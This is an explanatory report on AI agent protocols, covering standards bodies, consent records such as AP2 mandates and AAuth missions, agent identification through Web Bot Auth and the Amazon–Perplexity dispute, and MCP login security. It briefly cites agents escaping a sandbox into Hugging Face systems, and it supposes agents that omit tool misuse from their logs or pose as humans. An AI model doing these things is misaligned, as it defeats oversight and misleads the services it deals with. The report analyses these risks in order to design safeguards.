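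This is the most convincing arrangement available for anyone who thinks engineers need a mandate, but most of the people writing the standards still come from business. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of the committee writing the AI Act standards and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The standards are also written for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they usually wouldn't cover a hotel booking.

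At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, governments are the full members and companies take part alongside them. Taddei urged the agentproto group to build on the ITU's work. State votes give a standard some legitimacy, but not necessarily the kind that people who want safeguards have in mind, because governments that would like agents to name their principals to the police also get a say. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many African and Asian governments adopt as policy.

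The Chinese state approves national standards itself, but Chinese companies also work through open standards bodies. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists nine people who asked the IETF for the Vienna session. Three gave Huawei addresses, one Alibaba and one China Mobile, and none gave an address at Anthropic or Google. Huawei's engineers took part as individuals under the same rules as everyone else, so companies that stay away have little reason to complain about who takes part.

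### Who turns up

Nearly all of this work is formally open, but following it takes staff. Anyone can post to an IETF list, and anyone can read and write in the W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group, where people discuss ideas before any formal standard exists. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives* shows 11 messages in September 2026 and 132 in October, which is more than four a day on one list. Flanagan counts ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU among the other bodies developing AI standards. A large company can put someone in each, but a consumer organisation with one technologist could not keep up with half of them.

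The eight people who presented the Vienna proposals worked for five companies. That is normal for the IETF, where employers pay for most of the time spent on specifications. The presenters did consider users, and their example was a traveller who wants to cancel a hotel booking. But they described the traveller's needs themselves, and someone who had argued with an agent over a non-refundable room might have described them differently.

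A company's influence also depends on each body's rules. A company that sends twenty engineers to the IETF can raise twenty hands, which is one reason chairs aren't supposed to decide by counting hands. The same company has one vote at the W3C, and at the Agentic AI Foundation its influence on the board depends on its membership level.

### Mandate and default

The claim that engineers lack a mandate is correct, though limited. Nobody authorised the people in Vienna, or the maintainers of MCP, to decide how much protection a traveller needs from a hotel. Mueller and Badiei's argument that rights depend on political institutions also supports this claim.

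But if a lack of mandate disqualifies the IETF from writing a rule about approval, it also disqualifies the company that would otherwise write it. Nobody authorised the product manager who sets a host's default to "always allow", and that person decides in private, without minutes, a mailing list or an appeal. The traveller can switch to another host, which is a real check on the company, but only as long as the hosts differ and the traveller can see how.

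The opposite claim, that leaving a matter open lets the largest vendors decide it, also has a weakness, because it assumes that a standard would take that decision away from them. An IETF standard might do so in part. At A2A, eight large vendors would write the rule, and a weak consent rule endorsed by them could be worse than no rule, since smaller hosts would copy it and a court might treat it as good practice. For anyone who wants A2A to require consent, who sits on its committee therefore matters at least as much as whether the rule says MUST.

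The standing needed to write a rule also depends on what the rule does to people who disagree with it. MCP's rule that a host must offer a way to decline leaves the decision with the user, so engineers can justify it without claiming to know what anyone should choose. Refusing to standardise a field for the highest price a traveller would pay also takes little authority, because hotels can still build it themselves. Requiring every agent to name its principal takes much more. A patient who wants to stay anonymous can't opt out without leaving the network, and whether to impose that is an ordinary political disagreement. Maintainers who wrote the requirement into the core of A2A would be legislating, but unlike a legislature, they wouldn't have to face the people bound by it.

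## Consent: what a protocol can record and check

Even if everyone agreed that a protocol's maintainers had the right to require consent, the maintainers could require only what software can put in a message. Consent to the Vienna booking involves more than that, because the traveller has to understand and approve the terms, and the agent then has to stay within them.

A protocol can carry good evidence that someone gave approval and of what it covered. If the approval's terms are precise enough, the recipient's software can also compare them with the booking. But no message can establish that the traveller understood the terms. Existing designs differ mainly in how precisely they record an approval and who checks the agent's actions against it.

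### What an OAuth scope leaves out

Suppose the agent needs access to the traveller's account with the hotel group. Under OAuth, the agent sends the traveller to the group's authorisation server, where they log in and see the permissions the agent has requested. If they agree, the server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent then includes the token with each request.

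Each permission is a scope, such as `bookings.write`. The token is reasonable evidence that someone with the traveller's login approved that scope. But the scope is only a label, so it would cover a 900-euro suite as well as a 380-euro room. McGuinness adds in *AAuth now has a mission layer* that OAuth standardises how to write scopes but not what they mean. Two servers can interpret the same scope differently and both conform to the standard.

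An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the label with structured data, such as an amount and a payee. In *AAuth Protocol*, a draft alternative to OAuth for agents, Hardt (2026) objects that both sides must first agree on the fields for every kind of request. Agreeing on them is workable within one service but very hard across arbitrary services. Payments are probably easier, since nearly every purchase has an amount, a currency and a payee.

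### A consent field for A2A

*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, May 2025) suggests adding a consent field to A2A's messages or tasks. Before sharing sensitive data, an agent would have to get the user's explicit approval for the type of data, the purpose and the recipient.

They also proposed six other changes:

- Tokens for sensitive operations would expire within 30 seconds to five minutes.
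- Users would confirm sensitive transactions with strong authentication, such as a fingerprint or a code sent by text message.
- Scopes would be as narrow as "payment of $1000 to Hotel X on Date Y".
- Sensitive data would go directly from the user to the service, bypassing the agents in between.
- One approval could cover a series of related payments.
- A2A would support payment rules such as the EU's PSD2, which requires strong authentication for certain transactions.

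In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday. The user first lets it share the dates they are free, but not the rest of their calendar. They then approve $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi in one step. The bank issues a five-minute token for those payments and asks the user to confirm them.

The bank asks the user directly, so its confirmation is much better evidence than a consent field that an agent could fill in by itself. The five-minute limit is harder to apply widely, because it suits a user who is waiting for the booking to go through but not one who asks an agent to watch prices overnight.

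### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which can run as an extension of A2A, was designed for both cases. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. A working group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for agent payments. The donation became public on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

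The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, records approval in two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the traveller is present, they see the final offer and approve it. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, in what AP2 calls open mandates, and the booking goes as follows:

1. The traveller's agent drafts the open mandates, including the 400-euro limit.
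2. A "Trusted Surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of an AI model, shows them to the traveller. The traveller authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they can expire after 24 hours.
3. The agent finds a room for 380 euros, and the hotel sends a signed offer.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. They contain a hash of the offer, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
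5. The credential provider, which supplies the traveller's payment details, checks the payment against the traveller's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token.
6. The hotel checks that the offer is the one it made and that it meets the traveller's conditions. It then starts the payment, and the hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The credential provider and the hotel MUST make these checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A hijacked agent therefore can't get the credential provider to accept 430 euros. The hotel's check is less independent because the hotel wants to sell the room. But if the hotel ignores one of the traveller's conditions, the signed records will help the traveller prove it.

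AP2 offers less certainty about the approval itself. It defines the Trusted Surface as one "trusted to get informed user consent", which assumes that the consent is informed without showing it. The company that makes the agent may also run this surface, and in one arrangement that AP2 permits, that company signs the mandate with its own key instead of the traveller's. The mandate then proves only that the company vouches for the traveller's approval.

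The mandate also has no ready-made way to specify a refundable room. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists constraints on merchants, items, amounts, budgets, payees and payment dates, among other things, but not on refunds. The agent could list the codes of acceptable refundable rooms if it knew them in advance. Otherwise, someone would have to define a new constraint, with its own data format and evaluation method, and hotels would have to describe their cancellation terms in a form that software could compare.

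Version 0.2 of AP2 also doesn't cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If the traveller's agent hands the whole job to a specialist travel agent, the specialist can't simply inherit the 400-euro authority under the current rules.

### A token for one task

AGNTCY has sketched a token that could follow a job through several agents. Its example concerns an engineer who lets an agent restart a payment service. A version for the hotel's 95-euro deposit might contain:

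- the traveller's identifier and the time the token expires;
- a fingerprint of the key that the agent must use to prove the token belongs to it;
- the identifier of the A2A task;
- the permitted action and where the agent may perform it, here charging one deposit at one hotel;
- the agent now acting, with the agent that delegated the job nested inside.

The hotel's payment server could reject a second deposit if it tracked which tokens had been used. It could also reject a minibar charge, because the token doesn't permit that action. Neither check would be possible with a general permission to charge the card. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, and nobody has settled their format or how servers should validate them. A2A's working draft does forbid agents from treating a pause for authorisation as permission in itself, or assuming that a credential obtained during the pause covers later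 messages in the same task.

AGNTCY argues that an agent's authority should be limited to its task, and cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower tokens would limit what an agent can do with its own credentials, but they wouldn't stop an agent that exploits a flaw to bypass the credential check.

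The nested list of agents helps show who passed the job to whom, but it also reveals to the hotel which other agents the traveller uses. Hardt included such a chain in the August 2026 revision of AAuth and removed it in September. Hardt argues in the September draft that a service already knows its immediate caller and can't evaluate agents further up the chain, with which it has no relationship. AAuth instead keeps the history on a server that represents the traveller. This protects privacy, but a hotel that disputes a charge will need records from the traveller's side.

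### Approving a mission

AAuth's "person server" also manages missions, which are plain-language descriptions of a job. In the draft's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of "around $5k", and to show them an itinerary before booking. The person can question the agent and edit the proposal before approving it. The server then stores the approved text and calculates a hash of it, which goes into the tokens the agent uses for the job.

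When the agent later asks for access to a hotel's booking service, the person server compares the request with the mission and with the agent's earlier actions. If the chosen hotel is full, the agent records a change of plan, which the server can accept or refer to the person. The original text stays fixed, so anyone auditing the trip must also read the accepted changes.

The hash is good evidence of which text the person approved, but it doesn't show that a $5,300 trip falls within "around $5k". In a critique of an early AAuth draft, McGuinness argues that systems could link an action to a mission but couldn't prove that the action stayed inside it. That criticism still applies to the September 2026 revision, although the revision now records why a mission ended.

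Hardt defends using prose by arguing that some questions have no mechanical answer, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. A person, or an AI system acting for them, can judge that. This is a fair reason to have missions, but not to leave out a firm spending limit when the person has one. The best arrangement for Vienna would probably use a mission to describe the kind of hotel the traveller wants and a mandate to cap the price.

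AAuth can also list the tools the person approved, but the protocol doesn't stop the agent from using others. The agent runs its tools locally, where no other party can observe them. The list helps mainly afterwards, when someone compares it with the agent's log, but an agent that misused a tool might leave that use out of the log.

### Understanding

A protocol can still make it easier for people to understand what they are approving. AAuth requires the person server to display the hotel's description of a request separately from the agent's, and to label the agent's part as coming from the agent, because the agent "chooses the words and gains from being believed". If the hotel's own terms say "non-refundable" and the agent says "flexible", the traveller has a chance to notice the conflict.

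The person can also question the agent before deciding, and the draft recommends a limit of five rounds. A record of these questions would be better evidence of understanding than a "yes" alone, but it wouldn't be proof, because the traveller might ask about breakfast and still misread the cancellation deadline. A correctly recorded "yes" can also be legally invalid if the question was too vague, as happened with Europe's advertising consent strings.

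### Twelve prompts or one mandate

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the Vienna booking takes twelve tool calls:

- The traveller's agent makes six: one search, three requests for room details, a calendar check and a payment of 380 euros.
- The hotel group's agent makes four, to check availability, calculate the price, look up a loyalty account and reserve the room.
- The individual hotel's agent makes two, to register the traveller's passport and charge a 95-euro deposit.

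In one design, the traveller approves every call. At 20 seconds each, the twelve calls take four minutes to approve, perhaps as long as booking the room by hand. The traveller's host can show prompts only for the six calls it makes itself. It could show prompts for the other six only if the two hotel agents paused and passed their questions back.

The other design uses one signed mandate for a refundable room, up to 400 euros, valid for 24 hours.

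| What goes wrong | Twelve prompts | One mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to 430 euros before payment | Caught if the prompt shows the new price and the traveller reads it | Refused automatically |
| The agent picks a non-refundable room | Caught if the prompt gives the terms and the traveller reads them | Refused only if software can check the refund terms |
| The deposit brings the total to 475 euros | Easy to miss, because each charge is below 400 euros | Refused under a total budget; allowed if a reusable mandate limits only each payment |
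| The agent tries to pay after 30 hours | The traveller gets a new prompt and can refuse | Refused because the mandate has expired |
| The agent books the wrong district for 390 euros | Caught if the traveller notices the address | Missed unless the mandate restricts the location or hotel |
| The hotel's agent sends the passport number to a marketing company | Caught if that agent asks first and names the recipient | Missed, because the mandate covers only the purchase |
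| The traveller wrongly thinks breakfast is included | Probably missed | Missed |

The mandate works better for anything the traveller can express as a number or a fixed list, because software checks it every time. For things the traveller recognises only on seeing them, prompts are better, provided the traveller is still paying attention by the ninth or tenth. Either design needs to handle the passport separately. Adding a single passport prompt to the mandate would cover most of the failures in the table with two decisions instead of twelve.

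### How people respond to repeated prompts

The best recent data on repeated approvals comes from coding agents, which often ask before editing files or running commands. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they approved without reading, since most of the commands may have been harmless. But people who approve nearly every prompt have little reason to read the next one carefully.

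Many users stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action in advance. This works for code they can change back, but less well for booking a non-refundable hotel room.

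Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people are comfortable giving it more freedom, so these figures warrant some caution. They also concern developers, who may understand a command better than a traveller understands a hotel's terms.

Controlled studies of older prompts suggest the same. In a 2012 laboratory study, Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing Android apps. In the accompanying online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In a 2015 brain-scan study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply by the second time people saw the same security warning, and fell less if the warning's appearance kept changing.

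People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users and warning designs, so design alone may not explain that gap.

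### Asking once

Critics of compulsory prompts argue that people click "yes" just to get on with the task, and companies then keep the clicks as evidence of consent. The findings on coding agents and Android permissions make this a serious objection to requiring approval for every tool call. The objection is much weaker against requiring approval only for rare, high-stakes actions, because people see those prompts less often and have more reason to read them.

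Supporters of mandates reply that a person can approve firm limits once and let software enforce them. But asking once helps only if the request is narrow. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) shows how much a single request can vary. The draft addresses a gap in MCP, which has no standard way for a tool to list the scopes it needs, so an agent may discover a missing permission only when a server rejects its call, and then has to interrupt the user.

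Under the proposal, each tool can list its scopes. The agent plans the whole job, collects the scopes it will need from each authorisation server, and removes duplicates and any scope that a broader one includes. For example, an agent that needs to read a document, edit it and create a calendar event would request `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, if the server treats permission to write as including permission to read. The user then approves one combined request per authorisation server.

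For the Vienna trip, the traveller might still see three requests, from their calendar provider, the hotel group and the payment provider. None would necessarily contain the 400-euro limit. Combining scopes reduces the number of prompts, but the agent still receives all the powers those scopes grant. A mandate restricts what it can do with them. The agent also has to predict which permissions it will need, so the traveller may grant access that it never uses.

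One risk Jia and Peng acknowledge is that the agent keeps permissions from earlier steps while it works on later ones, and may still hold them all after the job ends. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke the token at the end, but this relies on the agent to give up its own access. The other risk is "User Blind Signing", in which someone approves a long list of permissions without understanding it. They suggest grouping permissions by step and, optionally, asking the user to acknowledge the riskiest ones separately. Separate acknowledgements would bring back some of the prompts the draft was meant to remove, though these are probably the ones most worth keeping.

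AP2 similarly lets a hotel or credential provider that can't tell whether an offer meets the mandate's conditions return an `unresolved_constraint` error and have the traveller approve the final purchase. A payment standard could require that step in unclear cases and require automatic refusal above the spending limit. The traveller would then see a prompt when the hotel can't confirm that the room is refundable, but not for each of the three rooms the agent looked at.

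## Disclosure: whether agents must identify themselves

Before the hotel group accepts the Vienna booking, it may want to know who or what is making it. The traveller's agent could disclose four separate facts, which differ in whom they help and whom they burden.

| What the agent discloses | Who benefits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | People who would act differently with a machine, such as a receptionist on the phone | Users of agents, if hotels treat agents worse |
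| Which software it is | Sites that want to limit one misbehaving agent, and makers whose name impostors borrow | Small makers that no site recognises |
| Who operates it | Anyone who needs somebody to complain to or sue | People who run their own agents |
| For whom it acts | The hotel, which can pursue a no-show, and a principal whom someone might impersonate | The principal, who loses privacy |

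If a large company runs the agent, the hotel can learn the company's name without learning the traveller's. If a traveller runs an open-source agent on a laptop, the operator and the principal are the same person. A rule that every agent must name its operator would therefore have almost no effect on the privacy of the large company's customer, but it would reveal the identity of the traveller with the laptop.

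MCP and A2A require none of these disclosures from the side that makes a request, though MCP advises clients to name their software.

### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and a range of network addresses, so a website could check whether a visitor using the name came from the company. Six used a name resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like ordinary visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

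The index draws on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of the 21 agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. Makers of business software generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy their products.

Websites can detect agents that don't identify themselves by how they behave. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the agents. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven, partly because some agents paste text or jump straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

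A site that detects agents by how they type and move has to record this behavior for all its visitors, including the human ones. When agents don't identify themselves, people who never use one may therefore lose some privacy too.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have mostly recognised agents by reading the User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the software, or by comparing the visitor's network address with a list that the agent's maker publishes. Anyone can copy the header, though. Dedicated addresses are expensive, and an address rented from a cloud company reveals little about who is using it.

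The IETF's Web Bot Auth group wants to add a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out its September 2026 draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. If the company that runs the traveller's agent adopted the scheme, a hotel search would go as follows:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private one and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its own domain.
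2. The agent signs its request to the hotel site with the private key. One header carries the signature, a second lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and a third, `Signature-Agent`, gives the web address of the directory.
3. The site fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.
4. The site decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

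A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the covered parts of the request. It gives the site a name that impostors can't forge and that stays the same when the company changes its keys. The signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and send correctly signed requests, then move to a new domain once sites block the old one.

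The signature may also cover less than a hotel would assume. It must cover the site's domain, the directory address and a few details such as the expiry time. Agents can sign more, but they don't have to include the page, the action or the content of the request. Anyone who obtained a copy of a minimal signature could reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expired, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. A minimal signature therefore doesn't prove to a hotel that the agent ordered a 380-euro room.

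Web Bot Auth therefore handles the second disclosure in the table well. It partly covers the third, because a domain often has an identifiable owner. It omits the fourth by design, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. It doesn't establish the first, since a simple script can also sign requests. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card describing their agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate, but these would be the operator's own claims.

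Signing requests is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, and that their draft is not a reason to treat unsigned requests differently, but sites can still do so.

### Naming the session or the principal

Under Web Bot Auth, all the customers of one AI company could share an identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. If the traveller's agent malfunctioned and flooded hotels with bookings, every hotel could report the same ID. The AI company could then stop that session without cutting off its other customers.

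An agent's ID doesn't have to name its user. Chan and colleagues thought that a user identifier might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see it. They recommended limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the hotel to verify that an agent acts for a specific person. It builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. A login provider issues a token describing the traveller, and a second token describes the agent. The traveller signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and until when.

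This kind of disclosure can protect the traveller as well as the hotel. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents today often impersonate their users in ways that outside services can't see. If an agent logs in as the traveller and books the wrong room, the hotel's records will show that the traveller booked it. A token that names both the traveller and the agent would at least show which of them made the booking.

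The principal's identity is harder to verify when one agent passes the job to another. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. A hotel in Vienna that gets the booking from the hotel group's agent would mostly have to trust the group about who authorized it.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an unidentified agent is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have made this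 possible. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet assistant breached its terms of service by entering password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and that it made shopping worse and created privacy risks. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon added that AI traffic forced it to filter out fraudulent advertising views before charging advertisers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Both arguments have some force, because Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing what software is using its customers' accounts and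 also earns money by showing those customers advertisements.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold and overturned it on 4 August. It held that when a user asks the assistant to do something on Amazon, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called this conclusion legally and technically right. Amazon asked for another hearing, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court.

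The August ruling is preliminary, and it concerns access rather than disclosure. It does not give agents a right to conceal what they are, and its reasoning doesn't prevent Amazon from detecting and blocking Comet by technical means. But stores in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers will find it harder to use anti-hacking law against an agent that shops in its user's own account without identifying itself.

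### Where the law already requires disclosure

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, including agents. Providers must design these systems so that people are informed they are interacting with an AI (DLA Piper, 2026). This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A grace period until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market. The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July, which are not binding but are meant to shape enforcement.

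The duty protects "natural persons". If the traveller's agent phones the hotel, the receptionist should find out that the caller is an AI. If the agent sends an A2A message that only the hotel group's agent reads, no person is interacting with an AI directly, so Article 50(1) doesn't obviously apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a clerk reads the message an hour later.

Some US states also have disclosure laws for bots. California's, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. An agent that honestly books a room without mentioning that it is a bot probably complies, because the law requires an intent to deceive. California's definition of a "person" includes companies, so a hotel group could try to invoke the law, but it would have to prove that intent. Under Utah's 2024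 law, businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers must generally disclose it when a consumer clearly asks.

Legislators mostly had in mind companies that aim bots at people. With the traveller's agent, a consumer is instead using a bot to deal with a company. None of these laws clearly requires one agent to identify itself to another, and none requires an agent to name its software, operator or principal.

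### The case against compulsory identification

Identification makes agents easier to block, and websites already block many agents that give their names. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 with the same software, changing only the name it gave. About 21% of the sites refused it as ChatGPT-User after serving it as Chrome, while only 0.5% refused it as Firefox. Retail and travel sites were among those that tended to refuse every recognised automated name. Site owners rarely announced these refusals. In 88% of cases where a site refused an agent fetching a page for a user, its robots.txt file allowed the visit.

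Many of these sites were probably trying to stop impostors. Anthropic's genuine page fetcher, which connects from a published address, retrieved 77% of the 180 pages that had blocked the researchers' imitation of it. This is good evidence that agents benefit from being able to prove who they are, although the genuine fetcher also ran different software, which may explain part of the gap. But the test only involved reading public pages, and a store that fears losing advertising income may use an agent's identity to block it.

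Compulsory identification would also give power to whoever decides which keys to trust. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused a bot with an unfamiliar name, compared with 0.9% behind Cloudflare. If sites began to require signatures, many would probably let one of these companies keep the list of trusted keys. A student's new agent could then sign every request correctly and still be refused because its key wasn't on the list. A change in one company's default settings could shut a new agent out of a large part of the web.

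Identifiers can also help companies track people. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that sites could track an agent's ID as they track cookies, and that a long-running agent could reveal much about its user's preferences. Companies might rank users and wrongly deny some of them service.

There is less evidence about overcharging. A hotel that knows an agent is booking for a wealthy traveller could quote a higher price, and the traveller would see only the agent's summary. Chen and colleagues found that 3–5% of sites changed their content for named AI agents, but nearly as many did so for an unfamiliar bot. The study compared page text, which could miss some price changes. It also found that a major news publisher gave AI agents a bank's sponsored text and left it out of the page that browsers received. So at least one company already tries to influence agents in ways their users can't see.

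### Proving a fact without giving a name

An agent can sometimes prove the fact a hotel needs without revealing anything else. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about a person or an agent. A government could issue the traveller a credential containing their name, nationality and date of birth, and the agent could show the hotel only that the traveller is an adult.

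Hiding the other details doesn't prevent tracking if the credential carries the same signature everywhere, because two hotels could compare signatures. Blind signatures can solve this. The agent generates a random number and disguises it. An issuer checks that the traveller is a genuine customer and signs the disguised number. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen. The hotel can verify the signature, but even with the issuer's help, it can't tell from the number which customer it belongs to. Privacy Pass, a standard the IETF published in 2024, uses this technique. Web Bot Auth leaves anonymous authentication out of its scope.

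These proofs answer the objection about tracking much better than the other objections. The hotel still chooses which issuers to trust, so someone still has to keep a list of them. A hotel that prefers a name can also reject an anonymous proof, unless a law or an industry profile requires it to accept the proof. And if a guest who booked with an anonymous token never arrives, the hotel has nobody to charge. A deposit would solve that problem, and so would a trusted intermediary that knows the guest's name.

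Whether a protocol can enforce a disclosure rule depends on where agents connect. In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues note that a service that expects only agents could demand an ID before dealing with them, but that this would be harder for a service that people also use. An A2A address is meant only for agents, so a hotel group could reject every unsigned request there without turning away a human guest. On the group's ordinary website, an agent can avoid the rule by posing as a person.

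I would make a signed software identity a standard option in A2A and let hotels require it for bookings, since they can fairly expect to know that someone is accountable for the agent. I would not require agents to name their principals. A hotel needs the guest's name by check-in, but not to quote a price. A booking extension could have the hotel sign its offer before receiving the name, so that it couldn't use the name to set the price.

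## Safety: authentication, risk labels, stop orders and logs

A hotel group that requires agents to sign their requests gains nothing unless its server checks the signatures. Most safety measures in agent protocols likewise depend on somebody building the check and switching it on. MCP leaves many of these decisions to server operators, and researchers have now measured what they did.

### How MCP got a login framework

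Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without requiring a login for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this to MCP's original purpose of connecting software on a single computer. Later revisions added authentication in stages.

| Revision | Main change to login |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework |
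| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a token is meant for them; clients get a standard way to find the right login service |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for unfamiliar clients to register with a login service |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered them, if the answer names one |

Authorisation is OPTIONAL in both Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025) and MCP's *Authorization* (2026), although Zhou and colleagues call the March 2025 framework mandatory. Software that supports authorisation over the web SHOULD follow MCP's framework.

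The rules are stricter for a server that adopts the framework. It MUST check that each token is meant for that server, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other. A payment provider would therefore have to refuse a token the traveller had obtained for a hotel search. But a payment provider that asks for no token still conforms to MCP.

There is good reason not to require a login everywhere. A server that searches public hotel listings doesn't need one, just as a hotel's website doesn't, and a program on the traveller's laptop can get its credentials from the laptop.

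### How many servers have no login

| Study | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Searched two indexes of internet-connected systems, then sent each candidate an MCP handshake | 40.55% of 7,973 live servers exposed tools without authentication |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Gathered candidates from eleven sources, then tested servers that spoke MCP | 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth |

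The second figure, from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), doesn't mean that 91.8% of servers had no login. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 29% of servers used a fixed token or key instead of OAuth. Adding those to the servers with no authentication gives about 70% without OAuth. The rest of the gap probably reflects how each study found and selected its servers.

Both results also include many servers that hold nothing of value. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations, and Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one July scan had vanished three days later. But one server in Zhou and colleagues' sample, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

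A server may also show its tools to everyone but refuse to run them without a login, as Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out. An earlier scan by Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 exposed servers. All 119 that the researchers checked by hand listed their tools to anyone, but that doesn't show that anyone could run them. None of these studies measures the share of servers that let strangers change something or read private data, which would be the most useful figure.

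A login doesn't make a server safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the result may not hold for others.

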